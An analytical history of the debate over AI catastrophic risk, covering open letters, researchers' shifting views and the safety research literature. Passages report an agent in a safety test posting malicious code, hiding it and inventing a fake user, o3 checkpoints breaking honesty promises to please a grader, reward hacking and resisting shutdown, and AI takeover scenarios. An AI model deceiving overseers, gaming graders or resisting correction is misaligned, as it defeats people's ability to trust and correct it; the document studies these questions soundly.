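In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The participants agreed on 23 principles, including one that called for careful preparation because advanced AI might transform life on the planet. Russell argued for concern in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. In February 2021 he debated Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies how people and machines make analogies. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell defended a motion calling the pursuit of true AI one of the "great existential risks of our time".

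Other academics in these years criticised AI on different grounds. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the harms of ever larger language models, such as the biases the models absorb from web text. They called the models "stochastic parrots" for stringing words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning. That December, in *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues called the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people "unproductive and dangerous", partly because it concentrates power in an engineering elite. Their co-authors included Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. The One Hundred Year Study's second report, also from 2021, expressed more concern than its first, but about disinformation, discrimination and misplaced faith in technical fixes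 rather than extinction.

### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that went much further than its 2015 letter. It asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

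The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but in the same paragraph they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or take existing systems off the market.

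Bengio and Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist better known for criticising language models than for fearing them. The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers on the list. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, but early lists included fake names. LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were among them, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then started to verify new signatories. Scott Aaronson's blog post on the letter, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, observed that many of the signatories probably agreed about little else.

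Bengio, one of the letter's most eminent signatories, did not regard loss of control as the main reason to sign it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind. He said it "would be technically wrong" to think that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He was more afraid of what malicious or careless people might do with such systems and their successors, especially to democracy. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority, because the risks become less certain the further ahead one looks.

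Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose parrots paper the letter cited, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds made the products look more capable than they were and shifted blame from the companies to the machines. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' outputs.

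Gebru and colleagues complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening. That slightly overstates the case, since the letter did raise propaganda, liability and the power of unelected technology leaders. But it did not mention exploited workers or the use of other people's data, which were central to their complaint. Margaret Mitchell raised a more practical problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and companies would have needed a definition to verify the pause.

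Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also replied that the speculative dangers in the letter distracted from real ones. They worried about people relying on inaccurate tools, and about security holes in programs that connect language models to email and other personal data.

Ng and LeCun objected for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that a pause would hold back useful work. Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea on Twitter, citing new applications in education and health care. He added that only governments could enforce it, and that governments halting technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. In an online discussion with Ng in April, LeCun argued that governments should regulate AI products rather than research and development.

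No leading company paused. Musk, who had signed, launched an AI company of his own that year.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton signed neither the pause letter nor a separate warning that 19 current and former AAAI leaders, including Eric Horvitz, published several days later. Metz (2023) reported on 1 May, in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. His absence from both lists was therefore no evidence that he was unworried, and the same may be true of other employees who stayed silent.

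Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. He had long thought that neural networks trained on text were a powerful way to handle language, but inferior to how people do it. When companies trained much larger systems in 2022, he came to think that the systems were still worse than the brain in some respects but better in others. He compared the technology with that of five years earlier, and the thought of another advance as large frightened him. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards," he said. In WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that his view had changed suddenly and that he now expected these systems to become much more intelligent than people.

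Part of Hinton's reasoning was about hardware. People share knowledge slowly, at about 39 bits a second in speech. Digital systems calculate exactly, so many copies of one network can each learn from different data and then share the resulting changes to their weights. In principle, every copy then benefits from all the training. He concluded that machines would surpass people even if their principles of intelligence were no better.

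Hinton was extrapolating from five years of progress. LeCun had warned about this sort of reasoning in 2014, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. Three more years of rapid progress have favoured Hinton's forecast over an early plateau, but they have not shown what a much more intelligent system would do.

Hinton's reasons for leaving Google were less dramatic than the headlines suggested. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article in the newsletter of Ng's education company, said he thought Google had acted responsibly, and he told MIT Technology Review that he was too old for technical work. But he worried that the money to be made from generative AI would overwhelm any incentive for restraint. Two days after Metz's story appeared, Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management heard him tell a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm, saying we have to worry about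 this."

### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio was at first more cautious than Hinton. In early May, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that neither Bengio nor LeCun quite agreed with Hinton. Bengio's concern grew during the winter and spring, and he later wrote an unusually detailed account of it.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that before 2023 he had accepted the usual arguments for setting catastrophic risks aside. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and would probably be so different from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and understood the argument about misaligned goals, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He was glad that some people studied safety,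 and he continued his own work.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed, and decided that the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4, released a few months later, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without any new basic design. Because he was working on a new method that might close the remaining gap, he changed his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between 2028 and 2043, or 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence.

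The new dates led him to read more about safety, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In his earlier post, he had mainly feared misuse. His concern shifted over several months, after the evidence about timing had already persuaded him.

Bengio also wrote about his emotions, including his fear for a 20-month-old grandchild. The BBC claimed in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied having said this, but he found it painful to think that the work might be destructive. He suspected that this pain leads researchers to prefer reassuring arguments. That may be true, but almost any opinion can be given a psychological explanation, and Bengio acknowledged that biases were probably affecting his own opinions too.

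His example from the history of nuclear physics is more useful. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. The two physicists could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Similarly, one AI researcher may be reluctant to announce a danger without strong evidence, while another thinks a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to prepare.

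In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that all three Turing Award winners had revised their estimates of when machines would reach broadly human abilities (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). If he was right about LeCun, the three had revised their estimates in the same direction but still disagreed about the danger.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped a short text would open up discussion and show how many others shared the concern.

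Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by the chief executives of the three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell signed, as did Peter Norvig, his co-author on the field's standard textbook. Other signatories included Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; several professors at Chinese universities; and Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel of 2009. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reported that the centre checked signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

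The statement contained no probability and no proposal. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent could sign it, and company heads could sign it and return to building the systems in question, as they did. The 2015 letter was similar in this respect, but the 2023 statement named extinction outright, so signing it showed that a person took the possibility seriously, or was at least willing to be seen doing so.

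The signatures are a much weaker guide to the opinions of the field. People chose whether to sign, and there is no count of the researchers who saw the text and declined. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, had an employer who would mind, disliked the comparison with nuclear war, or never heard of the statement. The press release described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. Their citations are a good reason to listen to them, but do not make them representative of the thousands of people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. The centre also wrote of a coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that.

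### LeCun, Ng and the Munk Debate

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought people were projecting human nature onto machines, and that an intelligent system would not want to dominate anyone unless its builders made it want to. Ng wrote that month that he could not see how AI posed a meaningful risk of extinction, and that it would help address real threats to humanity, such as the next pandemic.

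In October Ng went further, telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied on Twitter that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit this theory. His case is good evidence against the claim that commercial interest explains the alarm in general. The companies may still have had commercial motives, because Hinton's sincerity is little guide to why Altman signed. Ng and LeCun had commercial interests as well, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and LeCun worked for a company that was releasing its models openly.

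The two sides debated publicly in Toronto on 22 June 2023, in the same series that had hosted Russell two years earlier. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

LeCun and Mitchell, the opponents, disagreed with each other almost as much as with Tegmark and Bengio. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, although he thought important pieces were still missing. He trusted engineers to build machines that stayed under control, and compared the chance of an AI catastrophe to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell expected AI to remain well below human ability for a long time, and thought talk of extinction was ungrounded speculation that distracted from present harms. Tegmark answered that nobody could rule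 the danger out, and Bengio described how recent progress had changed his mind.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A final figure of 61 per cent also circulated, which would mean a six-point swing. On either figure, most of the audience still supported the motion after the debate.

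Even the small swing is doubtful. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and it is unclear how many did. If supporters of the motion were slightly less likely to reply, that alone could have produced the swing. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing. If 20 per cent had moved one way and 17 per cent the other, the net swing would still have been three points.

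### 2025: a call for prohibition

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a fuller alternative to the alarm. They objected to treating AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, as both utopians and doomsayers tended to do. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they did not mean that AI would have little effect.

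Six months later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which was more than the alarmed side had ever asked for. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A scientist who had signed the statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

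Hinton and Bengio were among the first of more than 1,500 people to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Russell signed too, as did Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who has also won the Turing Award. Hinton had also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Future of Life Institute reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but its list of prominent names did not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. All three had earlier called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but a ban would have applied to what their companies were building.

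The number of signatures rose to almost 65,000 by the end of the month and later passed 134,000. Anyone could sign, so the total shows how far the campaign reached among the public but very little about machine-learning researchers. The statement demanded scientific consensus before the ban could end, but it did not name anyone to judge when scientists had reached it. Hinton and LeCun have disagreed in public for years, and a ban that waited for them to agree might never end. Supporters may well think that is right for a technology that could kill everyone, but LeCun would see it as letting an unfounded fear block research indefinitely.

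LeCun did not move towards Hinton's view. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. For safety, he proposes machines that plan their actions under built-in constraints. These loosely resemble the constraint that Weld and Etzioni gave their software agent in 1994, and they have a similar weakness, because someone has to foresee what the machine must not do.

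### The positions in 2026

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, took the position furthest from Hinton's. She argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots under it is part of a sales pitch. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether AI endangers humanity, because AI is not a single thing. Her argument is a fair warning against careless generalisation. But people who fear loss of control are mostly worried about one kind of system, a highly capable agent that pursues goals, and they could state that fear without using the term.

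In March the Future of Life Institute published another text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its supporters, a broad coalition rather than a group of researchers, objected to companies replacing people in more and more roles and to the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions.

Paul Christiano gave the most severe warning of the year in November, at a series of public talks that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He had worked on AI safety for years, so he had not changed his mind as Hinton and Bengio had. He had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

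In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen opposing the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

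Wells, a Canadian journalist plainly shaken by the talk, subtitled his article "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano's quoted words were somewhat weaker. He gave even odds of a takeover if nobody slowed development, and a takeover would lead to deaths only with some further probability. He did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half.

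A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two forecasts are consistent only if the annual risk rises. A constant 10 per cent a year gives a three-year risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, while a 50 per cent risk over three years would require about 21 per cent a year. Christiano said that much of the risk lay beyond the first year, and that it would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions. These are personal judgements, not results from a model. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

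He gave recent evidence for his alarm, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then hid what it had done and invented another user to persuade the code's maintainer that its request was reasonable. Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people agreed.

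At the same event, Hinton said that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He thought the main problem was that a machine could be intelligent without "wanting what we want". The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) describes the series as a place for leading AI safety researchers to address the public, so it was unlikely to include speakers who thought the danger was imaginary.

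In the same week, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and restated the case against this picture. They called advanced AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly, but they thought the pace at which people and organisations change would limit its effects more than the systems' abilities would. In medicine, for example, AI might find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They wanted researchers to study how to speed up the trials safely, instead of ignoring the trials or treating the delay as the end of the discussion. They also wanted society to become more resilient to AI's failures and misuse, and regarded aligning the systems as only one defence among many.

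Kapoor and colleagues grouped many AI company heads with some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both believe that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but saw a growing gap between open-ended tasks and those where a computer can check success, such as mathematics, where software can verify a proof. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Christiano's mathematical results are therefore compatible with these rejections, and the two sides disagree about how long the gap will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer systems.

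## The research literature: accidents and catastrophes

A research paper takes far more work than signing an open letter, and it has to satisfy reviewers, who are mostly other researchers in the field. Published research is therefore useful evidence of which dangers machine-learning researchers would treat as part of their job, regardless of what the best known among them told reporters. Since 2015 they have accepted a good deal of work on accidents, but they disagree about whether it also addresses catastrophe.

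### The agenda behind the open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 came with a longer document giving examples of the research it recommended. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Oxford superintelligence researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the document with suggestions from people at the Puerto Rico conference.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" groups the technical topics under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means choosing requirements that lead to the behaviour people want. Security means protecting the system against tampering. Control means being able to correct a system that is already running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The paper then uses the same four headings for future systems that might surpass people at most mental work.

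A verification proof shows that a system's behaviour will meet a requirement ψ as long as its surroundings meet an assumption φ. A system with a correct proof can still be harmful, because φ may be false outside the laboratory or ψ may be the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to pick up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should be a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container, it will keep dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

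Under the heading "control" in the long-term section, they discussed Bostrom's worry that a capable system might resist being switched off or given a new goal. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such changes.

Russell, Tegmark and Dewey did not estimate the probability that such systems would arrive. They argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, and that people insure their homes without expecting a fire. This is a fair argument for a modest research budget, which is all they asked for. It is not enough to justify the pause the institute called for in 2023.

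### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Most of the field came to know the subject as it was framed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June 2016 by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper traced accidents to mistakes by designers, who may choose the wrong objective function (the formula that scores the system's behaviour), take too little care over how the system learns, or make some other error in building it. This definition leaves out misuse, privacy and fairness, which Amodei and colleagues supported as separate areas of research.

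They illustrated five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The robot can score well without doing the job | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Proper checks cost too much to make often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
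| Safe exploration | Trying things out can itself do damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

None of these is easy to fix. To limit side effects, the designer could subtract points in proportion to how much the office has changed since the start, but the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even then, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

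Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would avoid situations where it could easily do harm. They tried a measure called empowerment, roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can pass on to the future state of the world. But a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. Penalising empowerment might even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

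"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed small experiments for several of the problems it described. In one, an agent has to move a block through a simulated room without breaking the randomly arranged vases, though it hasn't been told to avoid them. The aim was for the agent to learn a general caution that would carry over to new rooms, whereas Weld and Etzioni's 1994 software agent needed someone to list the conditions it must not disturb.

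Public discussion of accidents had mostly been about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, and expected work on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

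Several things probably helped this approach gain a hearing at machine-learning conferences. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted poorly to talk of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling it a distraction from AI's real problems. *Concrete Problems* was much easier to accept, because a reviewer who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still agree that a robot should not break vases, and could check whether a proposed penalty worked. Researchers had already published on robustness and safe exploration, so for some of them the paper gave a common purpose to work they were doing anyway. It also came from people at leading laboratories, who wrote in terms the field already used, such as objective functions and training data.

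Later writers classified the paper's five problems differently. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and listed the problems under the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presented them as accidents that might arise with AI systems, and noted that later researchers had widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on society.

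### Is a catastrophe just a larger accident?

On one reading, the vacuum cleaner, Wiener's bottle factory and a machine that takes over the world all have the same fault, a score that leaves out something people care about, and differ only in how much the machine can do. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more important as systems grew more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. If they were right, research on keeping a robot from breaking vases is early research on catastrophe, and people can do it without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

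The other reading starts from how engineers make things safe. When a product fails and somebody notices, they change the design. This works only if the failure is visible, people survive it, and they can still make the change. Unlike a bridge with a bad weld, a system that completes its task better by staying switched on has a reason to conceal its faults and resist repair. On this view, trial and error stops working when the stakes are highest, and a good record with weaker systems gives little assurance that stronger ones will be safe.

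*Concrete Problems* supports both readings. Amodei and colleagues observed that developers could usually correct reward hacking in the relatively simple systems of 2016. A faulty system for placing online advertisements, for example, would lose the company some revenue until someone replaced it. But they warned that an agent that had found an easy way to a high score would not be inclined to stop. One of their remedies was a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that developers monitor. They admitted that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways.

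Whether accidents and catastrophes are one continuous problem depends largely on whether a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour afterwards. People who think they are one problem can point out that abilities have grown in steps, so the first attempts to deceive or resist should come from systems too weak to succeed. Others can reply with Bostrom's point that a weak system may behave well in order to pass its tests.

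### From game glitches to pleasing the grader

By 2016, agents trained by reinforcement learning had won video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues also described an automated design process that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The result was strange, but it was easy to see and did no harm.

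Other systems do well in training for a reason their designers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The usual remedy is more varied training. If the coin is sometimes on the left, an agent that always runs right will miss rewards, and training will correct it.

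Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, suspected that this cure would fail for a different shortcut. Companies train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn the shortcut of predicting what the grader will reward and doing that. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

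To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model had learned about the grader. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain behaviour and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised the test.

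Let *R*₁ be how often the behaviour appears when the grader is supposed to like it, and *R*₂ how often it appears when the grader is supposed to dislike it. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party each time.

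They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run for capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model could finish a programming job only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the job, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Δ therefore rose from about 0.7 to about 4.2 during training.

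The documents about finishing the job do not explain the 87 per cent, because the late version broke the promise about as often before it had any false documents. The 9 per cent is more striking, because the model became honest when honesty was supposed to earn reward. In 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew on average during training, though not equally on every test.

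This supports the continuous reading of where the danger comes from. A score stood in for what people wanted, training favoured whatever raised the score, and no superintelligence was involved. But varying the training environments, which worked for the coin, may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts each grader gets full marks in every new environment and leaves training nothing to correct. Such a model may pass tests of good behaviour for the same reason.

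The experiment did not show a system resisting correction. The measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. The second is closer to what Russell, Tegmark and Dewey feared. The saved versions were not the product OpenAI released, and nearly all the tests involved programming. The researchers also found the behaviour by inventing a better test, so trial and error still worked, though it took far more effort than moving a coin.

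### The rift between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who agree that AI can do harm disagree about which harms deserve attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". People in AI ethics mostly belong to the first group, and safety researchers who worry about catastrophe mostly belong to the second. The dispute became personal in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that, unlike his own worries, Timnit Gebru's were not "existentially serious", an interview cited by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

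Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split. Discussion of existential risk developed around agents that pursue goals, while ethics researchers studied a wider range of systems, including ones that recommend videos or recognise faces. Many prominent writers on existential risk also hold philosophical views, such as longtermism, that some ethics researchers find irrelevant or objectionable.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the standard complaint each side makes about the other. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This assumes a roughly fixed supply, which is plausible for research budgets but less obvious for public attention, where experimenters have tested the assumption. Critics of AI ethics argue that engineers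 cannot build a demand for "justice" into a model. That is often true, but many ethics researchers want laws and public accountability, which do not have to be built into a model.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) disputes the idea that near-term and long-term problems are unconnected. It argues that rules and research habits established now could shape how people handle much more capable systems, and that people working on present harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning developed by those who study long-term risks.

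Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and split the distinction into four questions: whether research concerns present systems or much more advanced ones, whether it concerns immediate or distant effects, whether those effects are well understood or speculative, and whether it considers effects of any size or only very large ones. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure mixed cases. For instance, biased software that courts or employers use today could entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of a present system. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought such cases had been neglected because neither camp regarded them as its own.

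They also thought the labels made people argue past each other. Oren Etzioni had answered Nick Bostrom by citing evidence that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. In their view, the real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

A different group of proposals sorts risks by cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted the categories of accident and misuse but added a third, structure, for harm from the incentives and competition around a technology. Their main example was the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the emergency brake off.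 The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

Structural harm can occur even when every system works as intended. If AI made it easier to track nuclear submarines, for example, a government in a crisis might fear losing its weapons and strike first.

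In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that "accident" had become a misleading word for catastrophe. He accepted that it had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems*. But he thought it suggested that nobody could have foreseen the catastrophe, and that developers would solve the problem by being more careful, even though their incentives push them to be less careful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted to keep some word for a catastrophe that developers did not intend, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger is someone using AI to kill people on purpose.

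Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a very capable system causes a sudden and irreversible event, as in most stories of an AI takeover. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. On this view, many of the harms that ethics researchers study are also possible steps towards existential catastrophe.

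This makes the quarrel over priorities look less necessary, but almost any social harm could be a step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to tell when a society is near the critical point. Some ethics researchers may also object that discrimination matters whether or not it contributes to the end of civilisation. *Bridging the gap* avoids this difficulty by borrowing a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The open letter of 2015 was roughly an agreement of this kind.

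### Counting papers and authors

Several groups have tried to measure what researchers publish. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. After reading them, they kept 383 that gave the need for safe AI as a reason for the work and had lessons beyond a single application.

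Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes research on understanding what goes on inside a model. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes work on corrigible agents and on agents that modify their own code. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, and that equating the two could put off researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction.

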